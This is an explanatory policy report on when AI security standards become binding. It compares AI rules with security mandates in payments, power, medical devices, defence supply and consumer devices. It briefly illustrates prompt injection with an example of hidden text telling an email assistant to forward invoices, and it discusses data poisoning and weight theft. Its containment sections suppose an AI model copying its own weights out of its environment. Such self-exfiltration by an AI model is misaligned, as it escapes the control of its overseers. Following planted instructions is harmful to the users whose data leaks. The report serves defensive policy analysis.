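# When and Why AI Security Standards Become Mandatory

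## What a mandatory AI security standard is

AI security is the protection of an artificial intelligence system against theft, tampering, manipulation and unauthorised access. It covers the trained model, the data behind it and the computers it runs on. An AI security standard is a written set of measures for protecting the system, covering who may log in to what, which files staff encrypt, what they log and how they test. A standard becomes mandatory once somebody, often a government but sometimes a customer or an insurer, can penalise an organisation for ignoring it.

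Most of the measures in an AI security standard are existing cybersecurity measures. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, starts from ordinary IT security and adds to it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard numbered EN 304 223, also treats AI security as a branch of cybersecurity. The argument for a separate standard is that AI systems face a few attacks that ordinary software does not.

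### What needs protecting, and from what

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, get the most attention of any asset. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid for the computing power, data or research that produced them. In an example from SecurityWeek, a trade news site, a criminal who copies the weights of a fraud-detection model can work out how it detects financial fraud and how to evade it. The bank using the model may never notice the theft, because the original file stays in place. A slower method, called model extraction, doesn't require access to the file. The attacker sends the model a great many queries and builds an imitation from the answers.

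Training data is the second asset, and the attack on it is data poisoning. If someone adds doctored records to the fraud model's training set that label one type of fraudulent payment as honest, the finished model will accept payments of that type. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the taxonomy of attacks that the US standards agency NIST publishes. In slides from the same year, Vassilev put the share of data an attacker needs to poison at about 0.001 per cent, or one record in 100,000. Developers will probably find the bad records only after training, if they find them at all. For that reason ETSI requires them to document where public training data came from, and recommends noting the web address and time of collection, so that they can later check a reported attack against their own data. US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies issued separate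 advice on protecting AI data in May 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

Attackers can also exploit a model's prompts and tools through prompt injection. A deployed model usually works from standing instructions, called the system prompt, and may have access to email, databases or payment systems. Suppose an office assistant that summarises incoming mail opens a message containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to a given address. The assistant reads the instruction with the rest of the message and may follow it. The NIST taxonomy, as summarised by the OECD, distinguishes this indirect injection, where the attacker plants text for the model to find, from direct injection, where the attacker talks to the model. The harm depends on what the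 assistant can do, so ETSI requires that an AI system get only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function.

All of this depends on infrastructure: chips, servers, networks, and the interfaces customers use to send queries. An intruder who controls the server can often reach the weights, data and prompts together. RAND, the US research institute, also counts the techniques and design know-how behind a model as an asset. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a company cannot secure them in one place as it can a file of weights.

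### Security of AI, and security from AI

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack, such as the theft of a chatbot's weights, or protecting people from harm done with a working system, such as convincing phishing emails that a fraudster writes with a chatbot. This report uses the term in the first sense. The British technology ministry (DSIT) made the same distinction in *A Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, which dealt mainly with cyber risks to AI and left aside those that stem from it. Measures against the two kinds of risk overlap somewhat. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, John Sotiropoulos, an expert commissioned by the ministry, put misuse out of scope but pointed out that access controls, logging and limits on the rate of queries hinder misusers as well as intruders.

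Containment is both a security measure and a safety measure. It means keeping an AI system away from computers and networks it has no authorisation to use, typically by running it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with few ways out. If a booby-trapped web page takes over a coding agent, the sandbox keeps the attacker, who now steers the agent, off the company's other machines. The same sandbox also restricts a model that tries to copy its weights elsewhere without any attacker involved. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for companies with the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, covers both cases. Its definition of "insider threats" includes AI models alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and it prescribes sandboxes to reduce the risk of a model exporting itself.

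A security standard is also different from a test for whether a company may release a model, and the code covers the two in separate commitments. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise to hold it back, restrict it or withdraw it. They also agree to guard the model against theft and unauthorised access. A company could guard a model well and still have to keep it off the market because it gives too much help with biological weapons. The two commitments are related, since a model that is easy to steal carries more risk. But the security duty starts long before any release decision, and for a given model it ends when the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download or securely deletes them.

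### How advice acquires penalties

A norm hardens when it changes from advice into a requirement with a penalty for ignoring it. Companies tend to buy too little security on their own because others bear part of the loss from a breach. Each step below gives someone a stronger way to correct this.

| Step | Who writes it | Who can penalise a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Government agencies, industry groups | Nobody |
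| Voluntary code | Governments or industry; companies sign up or declare support | Nobody directly, though a company that breaks a public promise risks its reputation and, in some countries, a claim that it misled customers |
| Technical standard | A standards body | An assessor, who can refuse a certificate |
| Contract or insurance condition | A buyer or an insurer | The buyer, who can end the contract or sue; the insurer, who can refuse cover or contest a claim |
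| Statute or regulation | A legislature, or a regulator it has empowered | The authority that the law names, within the powers it grants |
| Enforcement | A regulator or a court, case by case | The same regulator or court, through orders and fines |

The last two rows are separate because a duty can be law for years before anyone acts on it. Not every norm moves through the stages in order, but Britain did plan part of the sequence. After consulting between May and August 2024, DSIT set out to write a voluntary code first and then use it as the basis of a global standard.

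### One login, followed through every step

For example, a rule might require all staff who can access model weights to use multi-factor login. This means proving who they are in at least two different ways, such as with a password and a physical key.

AI security standards began as advice. In April 2024, the NSA and its partners advised organisations to require multi-factor login for administrators and to restrict access to model weights to a small set of privileged users under two-person control. An organisation could ignore all of this advice without breaking any rule.

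The voluntary codes differ in how firmly they call for multi-factor login. In Britain, Sotiropoulos lists it among the ways to protect datasets, prompts and other sensitive material, and readers may choose another solution. Signatories to the European Commission's firmer code agree to require it for access to the parameters of unreleased models, and to recheck at least every six months who and what has that access. This code is backed by a binding law, the EU's AI Act, and any penalty comes from the Act rather than the code. A company may decline the code and show compliance with the Act by other means, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on an information website about the law. The Act's duties for the models the code covers applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later.

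A norm can become more binding and less detailed at the same time. At the next step, ETSI requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential and to identify suitable measures for controlling access to models, but it does not name multi-factor login. An assessor would probably expect it, but a company could dispute that. In May 2026 ETSI went further in a specification for the computing platforms that run AI. Only parties with a verified identity and authorisation may use the platform's resources, and nobody may log in remotely to an account with full administrator rights. The specification still does not mention a second factor.

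A contract can restore the missing detail. ETSI recommends that companies check whether their outside providers follow its standard and whether their cloud contracts support compliance. A hospital that rents a model could go further and require in the agreement that each of the supplier's engineers use a separate login. It could then end the contract or sue if it found them sharing one password. An insurer could ask about separate logins on its application form, refuse cover to a company that answers no, and contest a claim from one that falsely answered yes.

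Finance has binding regulation that names the required control. The New York Department of Financial Services' *Multi-Factor Authentication* rule requires it for "any individual accessing any information systems of a covered entity", with a narrower duty for firms that qualify for a limited exemption. The rule does not mention AI, but if a bank keeps its fraud model on its own systems, an analyst who opens the weights needs a second factor. *Final NYDFS Cybersecurity Rules Take Effect*, from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the earlier version covered only access to internal networks from outside. The wider duty has applied since 1 November 2025. The rule does not apply to AI developers that the department does not regulate.

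The New York Department of Financial Services enforces its cybersecurity regulation partly through required certifications and fines. Covered firms had until 15 April 2026 to certify that they complied, according to Data Protection Report's *NY DFS's New MFA Guidance* (2026). Steptoe reports that the department obtained a $2 million civil penalty in a 2025 settlement over alleged violations of the regulation.

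### Results, measures and borrowed standards

The European standard leaves out the login because its requirement is outcome-based, meaning it states the result, "proportionate protections", and leaves the method open. A prescriptive requirement names the measure, and ETSI writes some of these too. For example, developers who share model components must publish cryptographic hashes of them, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file that let the recipient check that nobody has altered it. An inspector can check in a minute whether the hashes are there. To judge whether protections are proportionate, the inspector has to estimate who might attack the company and how hard, and competent inspectors may disagree. Named measures can become outdated, though, and the NSA and its partners warned in their own guidance that best practices would change as the field did.

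Many rules fall in between. Each security item in the European Commission's code pairs an objective with a named measure. A signatory may use a different measure that achieves the objective if it justifies the change in its report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. New York requires multi-factor authentication but doesn't specify which kind. JD Supra's *New York publishes FAQs on enhanced multi-factor authentication rules* explains that any two of three types of proof will do. A bank could apparently satisfy that rule with a weaker login than the phishing-resistant one the NSA recommended in 2024.

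Legislators seldom want to write such details themselves, and they can borrow them. A law cites a technical standard, and the cited text then binds as if it stood in the law. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. Until it happens, the word "shall" in a standard binds only those who claim to follow it, or whose contracts require them to. (ETSI's drafters may not even write "must", except in a direct citation.)

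What companies must do then depends heavily on how the law cites the standard. In ETSI's own documents, a reference with a date or version number means that edition only, and a reference without one means the latest edition, including any amendments. If a law used a dated reference, companies would have to meet that edition until legislators updated the reference. With an undated reference, a standards committee could change the legal requirements without a vote in parliament. Both options have drawbacks for AI security because the attacks are still changing.

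Standards also draw on other standards, sometimes inconsistently. The ETSI specification of May 2026 states that the baseline requirements for consumer internet-connected devices "apply" to AI computing platforms, but it lists the standard containing them among the references not required for conformity. A regulator who adopted the specification would have to decide whether platforms must meet those requirements.

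The EU prefers a looser way of using standards in law. A law sets a general duty, and a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, though it can also prove compliance in another way. A standard is harmonised only if the EU has cited it in its Official Journal for that law; publication by a European body is not enough. When Estonia adopted the AI security baseline at the end of 2025, the catalogue entry for the national edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), listed "None" under directives or regulations.

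### Rules for everyone and rules for the frontier

Some of these instruments cover nearly every AI system in use, while others cover only a handful of companies. The ETSI baseline is one of the broad ones. It applies to any business or individual that builds, adapts or runs an AI system, except academics whose systems will never be used outside the laboratory. Sotiropoulos's intended users include a small shop with a chatbot that answers shopping queries. If the shop rents its model over the internet, it has no weights to guard, so a sensible rule would cover its system prompt, its customer records and any tools it has connected to the chatbot.

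Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, hold weights worth stealing and attract more skilled attackers. Laws usually identify them by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. The European Commission's code requires each signatory to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include at least insiders and outside groups without state backing that are roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. RAND's scale of five security levels, which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises, goes further, up to well-funded state operations. A shop could not meet the upper levels of that scale, and requiring it to would serve no purpose.

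The narrow rules may still matter to companies they don't cover. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the EU code, as a minimum standard of practice, could indicate the norms that will shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide. The code also exempts a model from its security duties once the model is less capable than at least one other whose weights anyone can download. A competitor can therefore end a developer's duty to guard a model by releasing the weights of a more capable one.

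## How security rules became mandatory in other industries

Five other industries now have binding security rules: payment cards, the US power grid, medical devices, US defence supply and consumer gadgets that connect to the internet. The table below shows the lag in months between the first written scheme and the day that scheme, or its successor, first became binding on anyone. Two rows show a range because each has one date that gives only the year.

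| Industry | First text | First binding date | Lag in months | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards | October 1999, Visa's programme | 2001 | 24 − 9 = 15, up to 24 + 2 = 26 | Fines by 2005 |
| US power grid | 2003, voluntary standard | 7 April 2008 | 60 − 8 = 52, up to 60 + 3 = 63 | Fines possible as duties came due, over three years |
| Medical devices | October 2014, FDA guidance | 29 March 2023 | 108 − 7 = 101 | Refusals from 1 October 2023 |
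| US defence suppliers, duty | November 2013, contract clause | The same day | 0 | Settlement in July 2022 |
| US defence suppliers, certification | September 2020, interim rule | 10 November 2025 | 60 + 2 = 62 | Loss of contracts, from the same day |
| Consumer devices, UK | October 2018, code of practice | 29 April 2024 | 72 − 6 = 66 | No case in the regulator's list for the six months to March 2026 |
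| Consumer devices, Australia | September 2020, code of practice | 4 March 2026 | 72 − 6 = 66 | In force for nine months by December 2026 |

### Payment cards

Visa moved from a first text to a binding rule faster than anyone else in the table except the Pentagon, whose 2013 contract clause was binding from the start. Visa announced a security programme for merchants in 1999 and first implemented it in 2001, according to the payment processor Worldpay. The programme was a response to fraud. A history of the rules by PayJunction, another payment company, cites an estimate that online card fraud came to $1.5 billion in 2000. Mastercard, American Express and Discover soon set up their own programmes, so a shop that took several cards had to follow several sets of rules.

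The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)?* (2012) traces the common standard to an alignment of Visa's programme with Mastercard's. Version 1.0, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), is dated 15 December 2004, 62 months after Visa's first announcement. Its first two requirements are to use a firewall and not to use suppliers' default passwords, neither of which was a new idea in 2004. According to Verizon's *The History of PCI Compliance*, the card companies announced a joint council to manage the standard in 2006.

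Card networks made their security rules mandatory through contracts, without legislation. A network has a contract with each bank that handles merchants' payments, and the bank has a contract with each merchant. If a merchant breaks the rules, the network can fine the bank, which normally passes the fine on to the merchant. Visa reported fines of $3.4 million for 2005 and $4.6 million for 2006. A merchant could ultimately lose the right to take cards, which most would fear more than a fine.

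### The US power grid

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The official investigation attributed the blackout to overgrown trees, a failed alarm system and operators who did not realise how serious the problem was, not to hackers. That same year, the industry's reliability body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), adopted a voluntary cybersecurity standard called Urgent Action 1200.

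The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 then gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over the reliability of the grid. That included the power to approve mandatory cybersecurity standards, according to FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security*. A blackout that was not caused by an attack had helped lead to the Act.

In June 2006, NERC replaced its voluntary standard with eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which it sent to the regulator, FERC, that August. FERC approved them in *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), an order that took effect on 7 April 2008 with a three-year phase-in. FERC's chairman called them the first mandatory and enforceable cybersecurity standards for the country's bulk power system (Security Today, *FERC Approves New Reliability Standards For Cyber Security*, 2008). A commission official counted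 160 requirements in them (Binder, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP)*, 2008). Among other things, utilities had to list their critical computers, run criminal checks on staff with access to them and prepare plans for recovering from an attack.

FERC approved this text but ordered NERC to rewrite parts of it. The industry's draft let utilities apply "reasonable business judgment" and, in places, accept a risk instead of dealing with it. FERC told NERC to remove both exceptions. It also required outside review of each utility's list of critical assets, because most of the duties covered only what was on the list. The first binding version was therefore fairly lenient, and the rules became stricter later. Fines eventually became large. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by companies it did not name.

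### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on cybersecurity in new medical devices in October 2014. By then security researchers had shown that they could interfere with implanted heart devices and insulin pumps by radio, though nobody had linked a patient's death to such an attack. The guidance was advisory, and manufacturers who ignored it risked difficult questions from FDA reviewers, but Congress had not made cybersecurity an explicit condition of selling a device.

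Congress made cybersecurity mandatory for internet-connected medical devices through a spending bill signed on 29 December 2022. The law added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the new duties applied 90 days later (FDA, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*). A company that wants to sell a device with software and an internet connection must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, show reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list its software components. *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) notes that FDA had spent years encouraging manufacturers to take similar steps.

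FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023) gave companies a little more time by announcing that the agency would generally not refuse an application on security grounds alone before 1 October 2023. After that, a poor security file could keep a product off the market, a strong penalty that takes the regulator little effort to apply. But a device authorised before the law falls under section 524B only when its manufacturer makes a change that needs a new review, so a hospital can keep using an insecure older device for years.

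### US defence suppliers

The Pentagon, like Visa, could write security requirements into its contracts. On 18 November 2013 it added a clause to its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), that required contractors to protect sensitive technical information. A later version gave them until the end of 2017 to implement 110 requirements from the standards agency NIST. Under both versions, the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied.

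That made enforcement slow and rather accidental. In July 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. The case began when a former employee sued on the government's behalf. The settlement came 104 months after the first clause and included no admission of liability.

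The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to get proof that contractors met its security requirements, and Congress has since told it to extend the program to AI. The interim rule dates to 29 September 2020, according to the law firm White & Case (2025). The original design had five levels and relied on outside assessors. After complaints from industry, the Pentagon cut the levels to three in November 2021, according to *CMMC Is Official* (2025) from NFFS, a trade association of metal foundries. At the lowest level, a contractor now assesses itself every year against 15 basic requirements, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*. Faegre Drinker also gives one likely reason the Pentagon eased the requirements: the rule affects nearly 230,000 small entities.

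The rule that puts certification into contracts came out on 10 September 2025 and began taking effect in phases two months later (Inside Government Contracts, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program Final Rule Announced*, 2025). Officials have some choice about which contracts to include until November 2028, almost exactly fifteen years after the first clause. From 10 November 2028, every contract that puts sensitive federal information on a supplier's own systems must contain the requirement (the law firm Pillsbury, 2025).

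### Consumer devices

In 2016 criminals used malware called Mirai to take over large numbers of cameras, routers and other household gadgets. As ISMS.online's *Are You Ready for the UK's New IoT Security Act?* describes, Mirai looked for devices that still had their factory username and password and logged in. Its operators then used the hijacked devices to knock websites offline.

Britain published a voluntary security code for manufacturers in October 2018, and ETSI turned the same ideas into a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Lawmakers concluded that the code did little to improve products, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure*. The government considered a labelling scheme and dropped it. Many manufacturers told its consultations that they would rather face regulation than compete on security, according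 to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The UK PSTI Act Comes Into Effect*. Shoppers can't see whether a doorbell is secure, so a firm that spends money on security is at a price disadvantage unless its rivals must spend the money too.

The UK Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* had its first reading as a bill on 24 November 2021 and became law on 6 December 2022. Its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024. Ministers made only the top three of the 2018 code's thirteen guidelines compulsory. Manufacturers may not ship devices with a shared default password, and they must publish a way to report security flaws and state how long they will provide updates.

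Australia's rules for smart devices closely follow the first three principles of the ETSI standard and the British regulations, according to a factsheet from the Australian Department of Home Affairs. The law firm MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices* (2026) confirms that they replaced a voluntary code on 4 March 2026. Moving from the voluntary code to mandatory rules took 66 months, the same as in Britain, even though Australia could start from a finished standard and, in the later stages, a working foreign law.

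Enforcement has been gentle in Britain. In the year to March 2026, the regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), assessed over 100 products and checked more than 200 manufacturers' policies on reporting flaws. It described its aim as "building evidence for future enforcement". The formal actions it published for the second half of that year concern a fire-rated cable, door sets, toys and children's foaming soap. None concerns the security of a connected device, although the law had been in force for nearly two years by then.

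### What separated fast cases from slow ones

The quickest rules came from organisations that already had the power to penalise. Visa and the Pentagon only had to change a contract, while FERC had to wait until August 2005 for Congress to act, and the FDA until December 2022. After the legislature acted, the rules became mandatory within 3 months for medical devices, 16 months for British consumer devices and 32 months for the grid. In the medical and consumer cases, most of the wait came before the law passed.

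A ready standard seems to help mainly at the last stage, once a law has passed. The FDA could start applying its requirements 90 days after enactment because manufacturers had been reading its guidance for eight years, whereas FERC had to work through eight new standards and comments from about 70 parties. But a good standard does not lead to a law by itself, and the FDA's guidance remained voluntary for most of a decade.

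Some disasters led to legislation much faster than others. The blackout hit millions of voters at once, and Congress legislated within two years. Mirai's victims were mostly websites, and the owners of the hijacked cameras often noticed nothing. Britain's law took effect 90 months after the main attacks. Having a single regulator did not guarantee faster rules. The FDA alone controlled market access for medical devices throughout, yet they have the longest lag in the table.

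A strong buyer can impose a security duty quickly, but the defence case shows that it may struggle to enforce it. Visa had a reason to enforce its rules because it lost money and reputation through fraud, and it could collect fines through banks. The Pentagon needed its suppliers nearly as much as they needed it, and for years it had no routine way to check their compliance.

Five cases are too few to establish which factor made security rules mandatory. All five also ended in binding rules, so the table leaves out industries where advice has stayed voluntary, which have no lag to calculate. Averaging the lags in the table will therefore make the shift from advice to binding rules look faster and more certain than it is.

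### Whether the mandates improved security

Whether companies followed a rule is easier to measure than whether the rule stopped any attacks. The best series on compliance comes from Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*. Every year since 2018, their consultancy has listed the makers of popular connected devices sold by retailers around the world and checked whether each offers a way to report security flaws, which is one of the three things British law now requires. The share that did was 9.7 per cent in 2018, 27.1 per cent in 2022, 24.0 per cent in 2023, 35.6 per cent in 2024 and 40.5 per cent (199 of 491 makers) in 2025.

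The share rose by an average of 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025, so the jump of nearly 12 points in 2024, the year the British law began, is weak evidence that the mandate worked. The researchers greatly expanded their list in 2023, which lowered that year's figure and exaggerated the recovery, though it may also hide some real acceleration. A stricter test, which also requires a manufacturer to say how quickly it will respond, provides better evidence for the law. The share that passed more than doubled in 2024 and reached 27.7 per cent in 2025. Some of the new policies refer to the British Act directly.

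Panesar and colleagues also compared shops. They took the makers of the most popular devices at each retailer and counted those with a reporting channel:

| Retailers in | 2024 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) | +13 |
| Europe | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) | +16 |
| US | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) | +32 |

Britain has the highest level and the smallest improvement, but this is a weak test of the law. Manufacturers sell the same gadget in many countries, so a British rule can raise the American figure too. The 2025 sample also included at most 15 makers per retailer, which cut Walmart's from 29 to 15 and probably removed some of the obscure brands that do worst.

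In a smaller group from the same research, 44 of 48 makers of connected devices for businesses had a way to report flaws. This suggests that buyers can get manufacturers to offer one without a consumer law, since corporate customers ask about reporting and families mostly don't. However, these firms may also differ from makers of consumer devices in other ways.

A published policy can also be of little use. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but in 2025 the link no longer worked. The file listing tracker company Tile's security contact had expired almost three years earlier. The reporting channel is only one of the three British duties. SafeShark found that 92 of 124 products (74 per cent) failed the requirements, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non-compliance rates in connected consumer devices*. SafeShark sells compliance testing,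 so it has a commercial interest in reporting failures.

Breach-notification laws are the mandates whose effect on actual harm has been studied most. They require a company to tell people when it has lost their data, but let the company choose its own defences. In theory, as *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes it, firms will invest in security to protect their reputation and avoid lawsuits. American states adopted the laws in different years, so researchers can compare identity theft between states that had one and states that did not yet.

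*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used reports to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Corporate breaches caused at most 35 per cent of known identity thefts, so the laws could address only part of the problem. People who get a breach letter are more likely to check their bank statements, notice a theft and report it, which could make the laws look less effective than they are.

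A 2008 draft of the study behind this estimate found no statistically significant effect, and a trade newspaper reported that the laws didn't work. Adam Shostack fairly objected in his blog post *Please read more carefully* that the data might not be good enough to show an effect. By 2022 every US state had a breach notification law, yet the legal scholar Aniket Kesari wrote that there was still relatively little evidence on whether these laws deter breaches, in an abstract reproduced in Barnold Law's *ID Theft* (2022). In a later article, introduced in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, Kesari points out that the laws differ in whom a company must tell, who can enforce them and how likely harm must be before the duty applies. An average effect across such different laws may not describe any of them very well.

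Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the British government and launched in 2014, covers five basic controls such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The government says that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. This is the most impressive figure in this area but probably the least reliable, because most of these organisations chose to get the certificate. Suppose the certificate had no effect, careful firms made 2 claims per 1,000 firms each year, careless firms made 25, and only careful firms applied. Certified firms would still make 92 per cent fewer claims than the rest (23 ÷ 25). Some government contracts require the certificate. A study of firms that got it only to keep such a contract, comparing their claims before and after, would be far more informative.

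On this evidence, mandates change what companies publish and certify, and they probably reduce attacks modestly. The best available estimate is a 6 per cent reduction, for a type of law that does not require any particular defence.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

For ordinary AI products, consumer devices are the closest match. As it did for devices, Britain first wrote a voluntary code for AI and took it to ETSI, whose AI baseline became a European standard in January 2026, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). IDM, an Australian trade publication, adds that Australia frequently adopts or adapts ETSI standards. Because the institutions and the route are the same, the device case very likely holds some lessons for AI.

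Deciding what a rule should require is harder for AI security. Visa's firewall requirement and Britain's ban on default passwords made companies use old, cheap remedies that they had neglected. Prompt injection has no such remedy, because no setting reliably separates the owner's instructions from text that an attacker has planted. A rule can still limit what the model is able to do after an attack.

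AI security rules are also harder to evaluate. Card networks could count fraudulent payments to see roughly whether their rules were working. The theft of model weights can go unnoticed, so regulators could go years without knowing whether a rule on protecting them had prevented any thefts.

A card network can cut off almost any shop, but few customers other than the US government could make a similar threat to the developer of a leading AI model. However, a rule for frontier developers would cover a handful of rich companies with large security teams. The Pentagon weakened its certification scheme partly to spare small suppliers, and that argument would carry little weight for such a rule.

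None of the five industries offers a real precedent for containment, which means keeping an AI model from escaping the systems it runs on. The grid standards and device laws were written for passive equipment that outsiders try to break into, so they didn't have to cover equipment that might try to get out of its own network. Developers of the most capable models do have to plan for something like that. Regulators who want to set a containment standard can borrow sandboxes and access logs from older rules, but those rules don't show how much of either is enough to contain a model.

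## Guidance and voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2024

AI security standards began as advice, as they had for medical devices and consumer gadgets. NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. It is a general guide to managing the risks of AI, including unfair or unreliable decisions, and security is a small part of it. "Secure and resilient" is one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI that it lists.

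An organisation that follows the framework works out which attacks its system faces, evaluates how well the system resists them and documents the results. The attacks NIST mentions include data poisoning and the theft of models or training data through the interface customers use. But NIST doesn't set a minimum level of security, so an organisation could follow the whole framework without requiring two-factor login.

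NIST has no power to inspect or fine an AI company, and it wrote its *AI Risk Management Framework* for voluntary use. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to the framework's web page, and a revision is in progress. Having so many contributors probably made the text easier to accept and less specific. The framework can bind a company only where a law, a contract or a court refers to it.

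### The White House and Seoul commitments

Model weights became a public concern soon afterwards. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers, and anyone could download them. The head of the NSA and the US cyberspace ambassador also warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, according to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI. By July the government had briefed the leading developers on such threats.

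On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In one commitment, the companies promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs required it and set up a strong programme for detecting insider threats, according to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. They also promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying rewards.

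The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could leave the protection of its existing weights unchanged without breaking its promise. The White House also created no way to check what the companies did (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

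Sixteen companies made similar promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The clause on weights in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) closely follows the White House text. The signatories now included companies from outside the United States, such as Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Such a framework explains how a company will test its models for severe risks and what protections it will add as those risks grow, including security for the model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that have published one. Each company chose its own thresholds and protections.

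### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, went further and required some companies to report to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry. The requirement covered companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. They had to report who held the model's weights, what physical and cybersecurity measures protected the weights and the training process, and how the model had performed in safety tests.

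The order did not set a minimum level of security for these companies, so a developer with poor protection could comply by describing it accurately. Officials would still have learned from the reports which companies had the weakest security, information that the voluntary commitments did not provide.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from companies with relevant activities, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed. Wang and colleagues note that the White House commitments stayed in place. These commitments outlasted the legal duty because a new president could cancel the order with a signature but had no particular reason to release companies from pledges that required little of them.

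### The secure-development guidelines

In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. Agencies from 18 countries, including Britain and the US, backed the guidelines. They are mainly for companies that provide AI systems, whether they host the model themselves or access someone else's over the internet.

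The guidelines cover four phases of a system's life. In design, a company trains its staff to recognise threats and works out how someone might attack the system. In development, it checks its suppliers and keeps track of its data, models and prompts. In deployment, it protects its servers and weights and prepares a plan for incidents. In operation, it monitors the system's inputs and behaviour and delivers updates securely.

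The guidelines place most of the responsibility on the provider because customers usually can't see enough of an AI system to judge its risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) quotes them on this point. The guidelines have no legal force, but they gave governments a shared list to build on, and the British code of practice for AI security later drew on them.

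### RAND's scale for protecting weights

By early 2024 companies had promised to protect their weights, but nobody had defined how much protection was enough. RAND (2024) proposed a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and reviewed published evidence on attacks.

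The researchers sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. They then listed possible routes for stealing weights and, with the experts, estimated each route's feasibility for each group on a scale from 1 to 5. The score roughly represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company. Finally, they assigned defences to five security levels, one for each group of attackers. A defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks.

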